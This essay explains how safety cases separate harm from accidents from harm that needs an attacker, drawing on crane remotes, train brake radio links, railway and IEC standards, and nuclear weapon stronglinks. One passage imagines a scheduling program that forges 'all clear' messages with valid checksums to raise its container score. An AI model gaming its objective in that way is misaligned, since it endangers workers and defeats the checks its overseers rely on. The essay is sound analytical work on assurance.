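# Safety cases that separate harm by accident from harm that needs an adversary

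## What these safety cases claim, and why accident and attack are kept apart

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or put a signalling system into service. A reviewer examines it, and a regulator or board of directors then uses it to decide. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases have since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars, and developers and governments are interested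 in using them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

Some safety cases make an attack-only claim, which is that chance, error and wear will not cause a particular harm, so it would take adversarial optimization. Adversarial optimization is a search, by a person or a machine, for the inputs or the combination of failures that leads to a given outcome. The claim involves both safety engineering and security engineering, and each profession may assume that the other is responsible for it.

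Suppose an operator controls an overhead crane with a radio remote. When the operator presses a button, the transmitter encodes the command as a short message, and the receiver decodes it and moves the load. Radio noise can flip bits in the message, and the wrong flipped bit could turn a stop command into a lift command. If the crane's safety case says "The receiver will practically never accept a corrupted message as valid," what would justify that claim?

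### Claim, evidence, argument, defeater

The sentence is a claim, a statement about the crane that is either true or false. The evidence for it starts with the checksum, a few extra bits that the transmitter computes from the message by a fixed rule. The receiver applies the same rule to the message it received and discards the message if the result differs from the checksum. If noise turned the whole message into a random string, a 32-bit checksum would match by chance about once in 2^32 (4.3 billion) tries.

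Ordinary noise is milder and flips only a few bits, so designers can choose a checksum that is certain to catch the errors. The Hamming distance of a checksum is the smallest number of simultaneous bit errors that can get past it. Hoist Magazine, in a guide to crane remotes, describes a distance of 4 as easy to achieve and a distance of 8 as available. If each bit of a 100-bit message flips independently one time in 100,000, four or more flips occur in about four messages out of a hundred trillion. The magazine puts the chance of missing an error, with good techniques, at below one in a billion.

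The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. Noise corrupts messages, but the checksum detects nearly all of the corruption and the receiver discards the affected messages, so hardly any corrupted commands reach the motors.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, may be wrong. One defeater here concerns units, because one in a billion is a chance per damaged message. At exactly that rate, a receiver in a noisy yard that gets one damaged message a second would accept one about every 32 years, and a thousand such receivers would together accept one about every 12 days. Whether that is "practically never" depends on how many cranes the safety case covers and what the accepted messages make them do.

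Interference can also be a valid message from somebody else's remote. If the two systems share a protocol, the checksum will be correct. Manufacturers therefore give each transmitter and its receiver a shared identity code, which installers often set with about 16 small switches. Hoist Magazine lists ways this can go wrong, such as a manufacturer reusing codes or two customers happening to pick the same one. Sixteen switches allow 65,536 codes, so if owners chose at random, a port with about 300 remotes would have an even chance of two sharing a code.

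*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and proposes a method that has authors look for ways the system may be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues likewise consider a system unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. They also report that critics see safety cases as a source of false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

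The most important defeater for an attack-only claim is a person with a transmitter. A checksum uses no secret key, so anyone who learns the rule can compute it as easily as the crane's own remote does and pass the check every time. Doubling the number of check bits does not prevent this. In *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) reviewed the technical documentation of 17 vendors and concluded that the safety features of these remotes are meant to prevent injuries from malfunction or unexpected conditions. As a side effect, these features make some attacks harder, but they do not fully prevent them.

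Whoever writes the safety case can then add cryptographic authentication, which does use a secret key. It is easier to narrow the claim to messages that noise has corrupted, and to say that anything else would take an attacker.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) describe safety and security as disciplines with their own regulation, standards and culture. Their working methods are much the same, including formal risk analysis and the use of several independent barriers, so in principle one group of engineers could handle both. Roughly, they write, safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment.

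A deeper reason for the split is that attackers adapt to defences, while accidental failures do not. A relay that sticks once in 100,000 operations will keep sticking at about that rate after an engineer fits a second relay behind it, so the engineer can collect records, combine probabilities and compare the result with a target. The same calculation is less reliable for burglary, because a burglar who meets a second lock may try the window.

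Let H be the set of circumstances (noise patterns, timings, combinations of faults) that lead to the harm. An accident amounts to a draw from some distribution of circumstances, so what matters is the probability that the draw lands in H. If an attacker chooses the circumstances instead, what matters is whether any member of H is within the attacker's reach and how hard it is to find one. Even when H is tiny, a member can be very easy to find. For example, only one in 4.3 billion strings has a correct 32-bit checksum, but a cheap microcontroller can produce one in well under a second.

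The best-known names for this contrast come from *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which distinguishes the common task of programming Murphy's computer from that of programming Satan's. Murphy's computer is named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes programming it as writing programs that work despite random errors and mistakes. Satan's computer is a network under an opponent's control, which may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

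Anderson and Needham give the example of a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while the mainframe was busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip, so that a cash machine could check the PIN by itself. But nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number on the same strip. A thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. He then taught other thieves to do it. The design was good enough against accidental damage, because wear and stray magnets would hardly ever turn one account number into another active one.

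Flaws of this sort can also go unnoticed for many years. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two parties prove their identities to each other, with a core of just three messages. Seventeen years later Lowe found a flaw in it. Suppose Alice opens a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie passes her opening message on to Bob as though she had meant it for Bob. Bob replies with a secret number that only Alice can decrypt. Charlie forwards the reply to Alice, who thinks it came from Charlie, decrypts the number and sends it back to him. Charlie then sends the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. Every message is well formed. Trouble-free use of the protocol would not have been evidence against the attack, because honest parties never relay messages in this way. The repair was to put the parties' names in the messages.

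Real attackers are often far less capable than Satan, though. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management. So "only an attacker could do this" may describe an attack that takes a brilliant cryptographer seventeen years, or one that a petty criminal learns from a friend.

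### The two halves of the claim

An attack-only claim therefore needs to be split into two halves. The accident half is that undirected failure does not cause the harm, or causes it less often than a stated rate. The effort half is that anyone who wants to cause the harm needs at least a stated amount of time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. The two halves need different evidence, and either can be false while the other is true.

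American freight trains show how a safety case can be weak on the effort an attack requires. A device on the last car sends data by radio to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. According to *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the link relies on a checksum, and a person with a software-defined radio (a radio whose signals a computer program generates) can create packets that carry brake commands. These could cause a sudden stop or brake failure. However well the checksum detects errors caused by noise, it doesn't prevent this attack. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness.

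SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* includes two accounts of how much effort an attack would take. Neil Smith, one of the researchers who reported the flaw, said that the hardware costs under $500 and works from a very long distance. Chris Butera of CISA said that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialized equipment, which limits the feasibility of widespread exploitation. These accounts conflict over distance and equipment, but they also address different questions, since Smith was estimating the price of the hardware and Butera was mostly discussing large-scale attacks. A safety case would have to specify which account it relies on. SecurityWeek notes that a similar attack took place in Poland in 2023, when somebody disrupted 20 trains by broadcasting stop commands on a known, unencrypted frequency.

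The accident half can fail just as easily by itself. Suppose a railway protects its radio messages with cryptography so strong that no outsider can forge one. A train can still receive a wrong instruction, because the equipment that authenticates the message may have bad data to begin with. UNISIG's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis for Transmission System in Application Level 2* (2024), which covers the European train control system, lists potentially catastrophic causes that include wrong engineering data, wrong installation, and wrong route information from an outside source such as the interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. Any of these could put a wrong instruction in an authentic message and endanger the train.

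### What the label does to a harm

Safety engineers often work with an accident budget, a total rate of dangerous failures that the system must stay under and that they divide among the possible causes. Once they label a harm attack-only, it no longer counts toward that total. This is reasonable, because nobody has a trustworthy hourly rate for attacks such as forging a brake command. The harm moves to the security plan instead, and some standards provide for this transfer. *prEN 50159*, the draft of a European standard for safety-related messages on railways, covers intolerable risks of unauthorized access by defining an interface to the cybersecurity standards. The published *EN 50159* (2026) also has such an interface.

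The transfer only works if someone else takes responsibility for the harm. UNISIG's analysis shows how an attack can be recorded as if it were a fault. It considers seven threats to a message, including corruption and masquerade, in which a false message passes for a genuine one, and it rates the outcome as catastrophic if the protections fail. The usual entry in the column for causes is "any failure of the non-trusted transmission system". UNISIG explains that the real causes are more or less meaningless for its purpose. That is right for working out effects, because a train that overruns its limit does so whoever sent the message. But how often this happens depends almost entirely on the cause. If an engineer later attaches an equipment failure rate to the masquerade row, the estimate will leave out deliberate impersonation.

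Bloomfield and colleagues argue that considering security leaves the hazards unchanged but changes the judgement of how likely they are to lead to an accident, because the engineer can no longer assume a "benevolent threat model". They also include a separate category for known threats that people consider not credible or ignore for another reason.

The train brake link spent about twenty years in that category. According to Smith, the source for much of SecurityWeek's chronology, someone first reported the weakness to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent several years trying to get it fixed. The association wanted real-world proof as well as laboratory evidence, but getting it would have meant interfering with a train's brakes. In 2016 the association publicly disputed an article based on his findings. Eric Reuter found the flaw again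 in 2018 and presented it at a hacking conference. CISA published its advisory in July 2025, and the industry planned to start upgrading roughly 70,000 devices in 2026. Accident statistics could never have shown the need for a fix, because a weakness that nobody has exploited causes no accidents.

### Three sources of harm

Sorting harms into accidents and attacks combines two questions, whether anything selects the conditions that cause the harm and whether anyone wants the harm. The answer to both is no for an undirected failure and yes for a human attacker. The answers differ when a machine searches for a solution to a task and finds one that does damage nobody wanted, because the search selects the conditions that cause the harm.

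A scheduling program might be able to send radio messages to the crane and score a point for every container it moves. If it tries enough variations, it may find that a false "all clear" gets the next load moving sooner. The checksum will not stop it, because the program keeps whatever raises its score, including false messages with correct checksums. This can happen without a malfunction or an intruder. AI agents have already caused harm while pursuing tasks that people gave them.

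Neither half of the attack-only claim fits the scheduling program well. A failure rate from noise and wear is a poor guide because the program does not select circumstances at random. An estimate of the effort required fits somewhat better, but such estimates are usually based on a person's time, skill and motive, and the program has no motive to deter.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for frontier AI around an inability argument, the argument that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Its objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. They offer the sketch as an illustration, but this is the kind of rate that engineers set for accidents, and here it also has to cover catastrophes that a malicious user might pursue with the system's help. For more capable systems, they expect developers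 to argue that the safeguards are effective, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. Neither a component failure rate nor an estimate of what a human attacker would have to spend supports a claim about what a system will do with its capabilities.

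## Wording the claim and deciding what may be left out

Suppose the crane's safety case contains the sentence "Only a hacker could make the hoist start by itself." A reviewer can't tell how rare accidental starts have to be, whether a disgruntled installer counts as a hacker, or whether the claim is still meant to hold in ten years. In a 2016 article, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that top-level claims such as "the system is adequately secure" are too vague or have no evidence that bears on them directly, so the safety case's author has to break them into subclaims that evidence can support or refute. To make an attack-only claim testable, the author needs to name the outcome, the boundary of the system, the excluded causes, the assumed attacker and the date the claim expires.

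### Rewriting the claim

With invented numbers, the claim about the crane might become:

> On the terminal's 40 cranes, a hoist will start without a command from its own operator less than once in 10,000 crane-years, counting all causes except deliberate acts. A person outside the fence who has a programmable radio and the published manuals, but no paired remote or secret key, would need at least 30 days of expert work to make a hoist start this way. The claim covers everything between the operator's button and the hoist motor, including the laptop that installers use to set identity codes. It lapses on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the terminal connects the crane network to another network or somebody publishes an attack.

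The outcome in the claim is a movement of the hoist, because a moving load can injure people whatever route the command took. The wording "the receiver accepts a corrupted message" would cover only one of the possible routes.

Once in 10,000 crane-years is about once in 88 million hours, or one start every 250 years across the whole terminal. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions in electronic and programmable systems, does not support replacing that figure with "never". The committee draft of its third edition, CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits how low a failure rate engineers may set as a target. For a single system in continuous operation, the lowest target is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. According to a note in the draft, simple systems may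 achieve a lower rate.

A reviewer can also check a stated rate. If the claim is true, the chance of two or more unexplained starts in the first 1,000 crane-years is about 1 in 200, so two would be a good reason to withdraw it. But forty cranes take 25 years to accumulate 1,000 crane-years, so at first most of the support for the claim has to come from the design.

The boundary matters because faults and intruders often enter a system indirectly. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter on the security clauses of two safety standards, describes weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants. Operators charged their phones through USB ports in the control room. In 1992 a maintenance contractor, working remotely from an infected computer, loaded malware into a control system through a private network connection, and the care taken over the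 connection helped the malware get in. An author who drew the boundary around only the crane's radio link would miss such routes, so the claim mentions the installers' laptop.

As worded, the claim excludes only a person who starts the hoist on purpose. Malware written for another target and carried in by a contractor who presumably meant no harm would therefore count against the accident rate, and so would the scheduling program that learns to send false messages. This makes the first half of the claim much harder to support. If the author has no evidence about these causes, it is better to exclude them by name and state who is dealing with them. Exclusions can also cover accidental causes instead of deliberate ones. For example, Google DeepMind sets AI mistakes aside in its planning for severe harm and concentrates on deliberate causes.

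NPSA's *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, a guide from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, recommends that organisations examine their assumptions about how common attackers are, what they can do and what motivates them, and how far their demonstration of safety depends on those assumptions. For the crane, this exercise shows that neither half of the claim covers an installer who has the secret key and starts a hoist out of spite, because the first half leaves out deliberate acts and the second leaves out people with the key. The author can add a sentence about insiders or record that the claim doesn't cover them, but the old wording would have hidden the question. The words "outside the fence" also depend on a claim about the fence, which probably belongs to somebody else. Bloomfield and colleagues include such reliance on perimeter security among the assumptions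 that a safety case should make explicit.

Explicit assumptions also help to counter exaggerated reports of attacks. At a security conference in 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show how he could steer an aeroplane with an Android phone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that a proper analysis would show the simulated conditions to be unrealistic and help to rebut the idea that the hack works on certified flight systems. An author can start such a rebuttal from a safety case that already describes the real system and the attacks it must withstand.

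Finally, the claim needs an expiry date because its second half can become false even if nobody changes the crane. An attack that takes thirty days of expert work in 2026 might take an afternoon in 2030. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may greatly affect how long installed equipment can stay in service.

### Foreseeable attacks in industrial plant

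How much an author may exclude depends on the industry. IEC 61508 lets authors exclude a lot. Clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition requires engineers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, a security threats analysis "should be carried out". In IEC standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A safety case can therefore omit the threats analysis if the engineers judge that an attack is not reasonably foreseeable, or if they judge that it is but don't follow the recommendation. A later clause recommends a vulnerability analysis for any threats they have identified.

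Whether something is "reasonably foreseeable" depends on who is judging, when, and what they know. For instance, an attack on the American train brake link was hard to call unforeseeable once someone had reported the weakness in 2005. An author who relies on this test should record who made the judgement, when, and what they had read, so that a reviewer can tell when it is out of date.

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* points out that IEC 61508 does not require any specific action to improve security, and argues that the clauses in the two standards would not eliminate any of the weaknesses that Chatham House found. I think this description is right, but the committee never offered IEC 61508 as a source of security measures. The standard's scope excludes requirements for security policies and services, and its notes refer readers to IEC 62443, a separate series on the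 security of industrial control systems.

The third edition keeps this arrangement. The committee draft of February 2025 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, but does not cover the precautions that might stop them. Its scope also said that if a cybersecurity assessment identified a reasonably foreseeable risk, it was "essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases of the system's life. The scope that IEC (2026) now gives for the new edition omits that stronger sentence and refers to "security" where the draft had "cybersecurity", which arguably covers physical sabotage as well as cyberattacks. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 and the catalogue still lists the edition as in development, so authors are working to the 2010 text for now.

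Process plants such as refineries follow IEC 61511, which a largely overlapping group of experts derived from IEC 61508. The 2016 edition, with an amendment from 2017, is still the one in the set of parts that IEC put on sale in February 2026. Here the verb is "shall". Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, the sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The assessors have to describe:

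- the devices that the assessment covers
- the threats that could exploit weaknesses in them
- the consequences of a security event and how likely it is
- what they need in the way of further risk reduction, and the measures already taken

Another clause requires the design to be resilient against the identified risks. So whoever writes a refinery's safety case can put attacks in a separate document, but can't skip the assessment just because an attack seems far-fetched.

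Two details of clause 8.2.4 affect the wording of an attack-only claim. The threats include unintended events caused by human error, so "covered by the security assessment" does not mean the same as "deliberate". A note also allows the duty to fall on the plant's owner instead of the supplier, because the owner usually has the necessary site information. A supplier who writes "security is outside the scope of this safety case" should check that the owner knows.

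An attack can also invalidate the accident half of a claim without directly causing the harm. The chapter on the two standards gives the example of a chemical reactor that engineers expect to overheat no more than once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the reactor may wear out too quickly for the existing safety analysis to hold, and each overheating may look like an ordinary fault. An accident rate that relies on an expected frequency of faults holds only while nobody is interfering, and the claim should include that condition.

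### Railway networks and unauthorised access

European railway engineers start by classifying the network that carries the messages. CENELEC's *EN 50159:2010* defines three categories. In the first, the designer controls the network, which stays fixed for its lifetime. In the second, parts of the network are unknown or may change, but "unauthorised access can be excluded". In the third, the designer does not control the network and has to consider unauthorised access.

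The new edition, CENELEC's *EN 50159:2026* (2026), passed its formal vote in May 2026 and has a publication date of 9 July. It keeps the three categories, but its scope now depends on whether the risk of unauthorised access is "not negligible". The January 2025 draft defines a negligible risk as one so low that further measures would be unreasonable. Claiming that the risk is negligible is more modest than claiming that nobody can get in, and easier to argue about with evidence.

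The threshold in the scope changed between the draft and the final text. The draft scope linked to the cybersecurity standards where the risk was "not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context, and it can be well above negligible. So an engineer might have found that a network was in the third category, where the cybersecurity standards apply, and still have read the scope as not applying them to the risk. The final wording removes this inconsistency.

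In 2010 the standard addressed intentional attacks only if the attacker sent messages to safety-related applications. But the draft of the new edition leaves the specific requirements for the third category to the cybersecurity standards.

The draft is most useful to the author of an attack-only claim for its conditions on a closed network, the first category:

1. The number and type of connectable devices are known and fixed, and the safety case defines the configuration. Engineers review the effects on the safety case before they change it.
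2. The characteristics of the network, such as its cables and surroundings, are known and stay the same throughout its life.
3. The risk of unauthorised access is negligible, and engineers review it when major parameters change.

If the operator connects the network to another network, even a closed one, engineers have to check all three conditions again. A network that meets only the third condition falls into the second category, and engineers must review the risk of unauthorised access at least after every change to the network or its participants. These requirements are effectively lapse conditions, and the crane's claim uses one of them. The crane's own link could hardly qualify as closed, since anyone nearby can transmit.

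Even with a perfect classification, meeting the standard does not protect against misuse by authorised sources, intentional or not, which the draft leaves to the wider safety case. The new edition applies to systems accepted before its release only when somebody modifies or extends them, and then only as far as reasonably practicable. An old exclusion can therefore stay in place for decades unless its author gave it an expiry date.

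### Corruption by accident or on purpose

A manufacturer who sells the crane in Europe will soon have to meet a rule that has no separate test for attackers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, requires "protection against corruption". As quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, this requirement begins by calling for a design in which connecting another device, or communicating with a remote one, "does not lead to a hazardous situation". Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, describe the aim as protecting control systems against "accidental or intentional corruption". Their examples of weak products include radio controls that accept commands from any transmitter, as the crane's do.

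An attack-only claim covers only part of what this rule requires. Showing that noise can't produce a false lift command deals with accidental corruption, but the manufacturer still has to deal with intentional corruption.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Industry groups have asked to delay its cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) cites unclear requirements and technical standards that were not due until late 2026. According to IBF Solutions, the groups put the cost of compliance at more than a million euros per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing that hazards from remote access are not new and that companies that had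 not yet prepared would not do so with more time. In August 2026, after the EU had amended the regulation's treatment of AI, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave January 2027 as the starting date.

Under the regulation, an assessment goes out of date when the machine undergoes a "substantial modification", but this test doesn't work for deciding when an attack-only claim lapses. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. If somebody publishes a tool for forging the crane's messages, the risk goes up even though nobody has modified the machine.

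### One argument or two

Bloomfield and colleagues object to leaving attacks out at all. The subtitle of their 2013 paper is "If it's not secure, it's not safe", and they call their alternative security-informed safety. Safety engineers used to assume that a system was immune to malware because it ran on custom hardware, or that nobody could attack it because an "air gap" separated it from other networks. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the air gap is often a myth and that safety systems now use commodity hardware, software and protocols.

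To see how much difference security makes, they went claim by claim through an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. Some claims kept their wording but needed more support. For example, "The user's training is adequate" now has to cover security awareness. The claim that the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one that evaluators tested becomes much more significant, because someone could tamper with the device on the way. The evidence also needs another look, since someone might have compromised a testing tool so that it doesn't report what it finds. They also added a top-level claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. A significant portion of the case had to address security explicitly.

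This worked example shows where security could matter in a safety case, but it isn't a trial of the method on a real device, so it can't show how often security changes the verdict. It does give a strong reason not to write the safety case first and add a paragraph on security at the end. If an attacker can disable two protective barriers by the same route, an added paragraph can't repair the argument that the barriers are independent.

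The practical case for separate analyses comes largely from differences that NPSA's code acknowledges, although the code itself favours bringing the two together:

- **Competence.** The people who oversee safety may not be competent in security, so an organisation may need additional roles.
- **Confidentiality.** A list of threats and countermeasures could show an attacker which weaknesses remain. Safety engineers are used to sharing their analyses more freely.
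- **Rate of change.** Threats change faster than the hazards that safety engineers usually deal with, and need quicker responses.

Separate teams have drawbacks too. Bloomfield and colleagues note that clients do not want to pay twice for assurance, or to discover late in a project that a safety measure and a security measure conflict. For example, many railways and power plants are designed to stop when something goes wrong. This is usually the safe response to a fault, but it also makes the service relatively easy for an attacker to shut down. A crane that halts whenever it loses its radio signal has the same weakness, and safety and security teams that never meet could each approve it.

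*Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that existing codes give principles and some standards require the safety and security disciplines to interact, but that there is little advice on how to structure an argument that combines them. It provides a structure based on the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, a method for building what the group calls a co-assurance case.

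The three practical differences justify separate analysts and separate documents, but not separate claims. Whoever writes the crane's safety case can keep both halves of the claim in it, where the reviewer will see them together, and put the details of possible attacks in a restricted annex. The halves can also have different lapse dates. The accident half might remain valid for ten years if the equipment stays the same, while a security specialist redoes the 30-day estimate every year. If nobody has agreed to redo it, the reviewer should treat the estimate as expired after the first year.

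## Showing by design that an accident cannot produce the outcome

A design best supports the claim that an accident cannot cause the harm when the harm requires a particular pattern that faults and noise almost never produce. US nuclear weapons are a well-documented example. If an aircraft carrying one crashes and burns, the chance that the accident causes a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a million. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) traces this requirement to 1968, and the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* still lists it. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by counting crashes, so the evidence has to come from the design.

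### Twenty-four choices in a row

Cables, connectors and computers link an aircraft's cockpit to the nuclear weapon it carries, and a fire can short them together in more ways than anyone could analyse. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops safety systems for US nuclear weapons, avoided having to predict what this equipment would do. They placed a device called a stronglink in the weapon. The stronglink isolates the parts needed for a detonation until it receives one particular sequence of inputs, the unique signal.

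The signal consists of 24 events, each of type A or type B. If an event matches the next one in the stronglink's pattern, the mechanism moves forward one place. If it doesn't match, the mechanism locks in a safe position. Mueller and colleagues compare this to a maze in which nobody can turn back, so a single wrong turn ends the journey. Stray voltage can easily produce an A or a B, and the engineers don't try to prevent that but rely instead on the order of the events.

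If an accident produced As and Bs like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting all 24 right would be (1/2)^24, or about one in 17 million. Half of these accidents would lock the device at the first event, and about one in a thousand would get past the tenth.

Locking after a wrong event matters as much as the length of the sequence. If the device instead ignored wrong events and waited for the right one, each step would take two random events on average, and a random stream would open the lock after about 48 events.

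Some stronglinks can reset and accept another attempt. For these, Mueller and colleagues multiply the chance that one attempt succeeds by the number of attempts that could occur during an accident. They assume that an electrical fault might continue for 30 days, so the pattern has to be much longer.

### Why a fair coin is the wrong model

Mueller and colleagues warn against assuming that accidents are random. The order of the wires in a cable, the layout of a circuit board and the way a program works all make some outputs more likely than others, even though engineers can't find out what most of these biases are.

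The first example of a bad pattern is 23 As followed by one B. A fair coin is no more likely to produce it than any other pattern of that length, with a chance of about one in 17 million. But if damaged equipment produces an A 23 times out of 24, the chance of generating the pattern is (23/24)^23 × 1/24, or about one in 64, which is some 260,000 times higher than with a fair coin.

The remedy is to use 12 As and 12 Bs. If the accident produces an A with probability p, and each event is independent of the others, the chance of a match is p^12 × (1 − p)^12, which is largest when p is one half. If the equipment produces either type nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 3 in ten trillion. As long as the events are independent, the engineers don't need to know the bias, because any bias makes a match less likely than a fair coin would.

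However, events in an accident may not be independent. A live wire could swing back and forth between two contacts, one producing an A and the other a B. A pattern that alternates between A and B has 12 of each, and the swinging wire would generate it if it touched the right contact first. The table compares three patterns under three kinds of accident.

| Pattern | Fair coin | A produced 23 times in 24 | Strict alternation, random start |
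|---|---|---|---|
| 23 As, then one B | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 64 | 0 |
| A and B alternating | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 61 quadrillion | 1 in 2 |
| 12 As and 12 Bs in an irregular order | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 61 quadrillion | 0 |

Mueller and colleagues also balance the pairs to guard against such dependence, so that A and B are each followed about equally often by A and by B. Even if each event depends on the one before it in the least favourable way, and the first event happens to be right, their formula gives a chance of about one in 8 million that the rest of the pattern will be right too.

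This protection covers only one step of memory. The repeating sequence ABBAABBA passes both tests of balance, yet a machine that repeats itself every four steps could produce it. The engineers therefore added rules from experience, such as allowing no more than four identical events in a row and rejecting anything periodic. Cooper describes a pattern that does well on the usual statistical tests for randomness but differs in only one place from the output of a very simple and common circuit. He reports that experienced staff could reject a pattern because it made them uncomfortable. Such a judgment is hard to audit, but it is probably better than trusting a set of tests that Cooper's example had passed.

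In the early 1970s, Sandia considered simpler designs, such as choosing a waveform that no equipment used and forbidding designers from using it. Mueller and colleagues explain that somebody would have had to check that nothing in the weapon system could produce the waveform, even in a fire. The engineers also couldn't find a waveform that no designer would ever want.

### How dependence gets back in

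A good pattern is not enough if the equipment that carries it handles several events together. Suppose a computer stores all 24 events in one message. A single fault that sends the wrong message could deliver the whole signal, so the relevant probability would be the chance of that fault, not 2^-24. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* calls probability estimates for accidental signals deceptive, because they depend on what else the channel carries and analysts often neglect dependence.

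Cooper repeats a colleague's analogy in which safety depends on nobody saying "Albuquerque" by accident on a certain telephone line. People do say the word, and a crossed line could deliver it in a single call. If the sender has to make eleven calls and give one letter in each, the line would have to cross in the right way eleven times to deliver the word by accident.

He also shows how much the number of options per event matters. With four possible types at each step, a fair draw produces the pattern ABCD one time in 256. A well-chosen pattern of eight events with two types is equally unlikely. But if each event can depend on the previous one, a fault that steps through its outputs in order will produce ABCD whenever it starts at A, or one time in four. Under the same condition, the worst-case chance of producing the eight-event pattern is one in 216.

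The Sandia rules follow from this: the channel must carry one event at a time, treat every event alike and hold no copy of the pattern. In 1989, when digital links made it tempting to combine events, three Sandia directors confirmed in writing that each event needed its own message. Tests must use a different pattern, because a correct signal might remain in some memory until a live weapon is connected.

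Making the system easier to operate can conflict with these rules. Mueller and colleagues criticize an arrangement in which the operator typed eight characters and a device further along expanded them into 47 events. There are about 140 trillion sequences of 47 two-way events, but only 4.3 billion sequences of eight characters with 16 options each. Someone who looked only at the stronglink would miss this reduction, because it still receives 47 events. The expander also cannot produce many of the wrong sequences that would have locked the stronglink, such as simple alternation.

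### What the small number does not cover

The engineers aimed for each safety subsystem to fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, and used two subsystems to reach one in a million. The figure of 6 in 100 million applies to the pattern of 24 events, and they did not claim that the weapon was that safe. The figure could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still be about one in 17,000, well inside the target for a subsystem. Mueller and colleagues say that the choice of 24 events rests partly on engineering judgement and may have weaknesses that nobody has recognized.

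Cooper adds that an accident may bypass the lock, by mechanical damage or by an electrical path around it. If the chance of a bypass were one in 5,000, the subsystem's chance of failure would also be one in 5,000, and doubling the length of the pattern would not noticeably change it. The two subsystems' chances of failure can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If both stronglinks used the same pattern, an accident that generated it once might open both, so Sandia gives them unrelated patterns.

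The pattern is usually unclassified. Keeping it secret would not strengthen the case against accidents, because publishing the sequence does not make a burning cable more likely to produce it. But anyone who knows the pattern and can reach the right input can send it deliberately, so the odds of matching it by chance don't apply to them. Mueller and colleagues apply the same distinction to the seals and covers on the operator's controls, which they intend to stop a "friendly fiddler" and "not a determined adversary".

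Other measures guard against misuse. The Department of Defense describes armed guards, barriers, screening of personnel and a rule that at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Some weapons also have locks called permissive action links, which require a secret code. In a safety case, the 24 events are evidence of protection against accidents, not against a thief.

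### A checksum and an authentication code

Most systems need to accept thousands of valid messages a day, so they can't lock permanently after the first bad one. The crane's receiver uses a checksum instead. A randomly scrambled message passes a 32-bit checksum with probability 2^-32, so a link that receives a million such messages a day would accept one about every 12 years on average, and would have about an 8% chance of accepting one in the first year. With a 16-bit checksum, it would accept about 15 a day.

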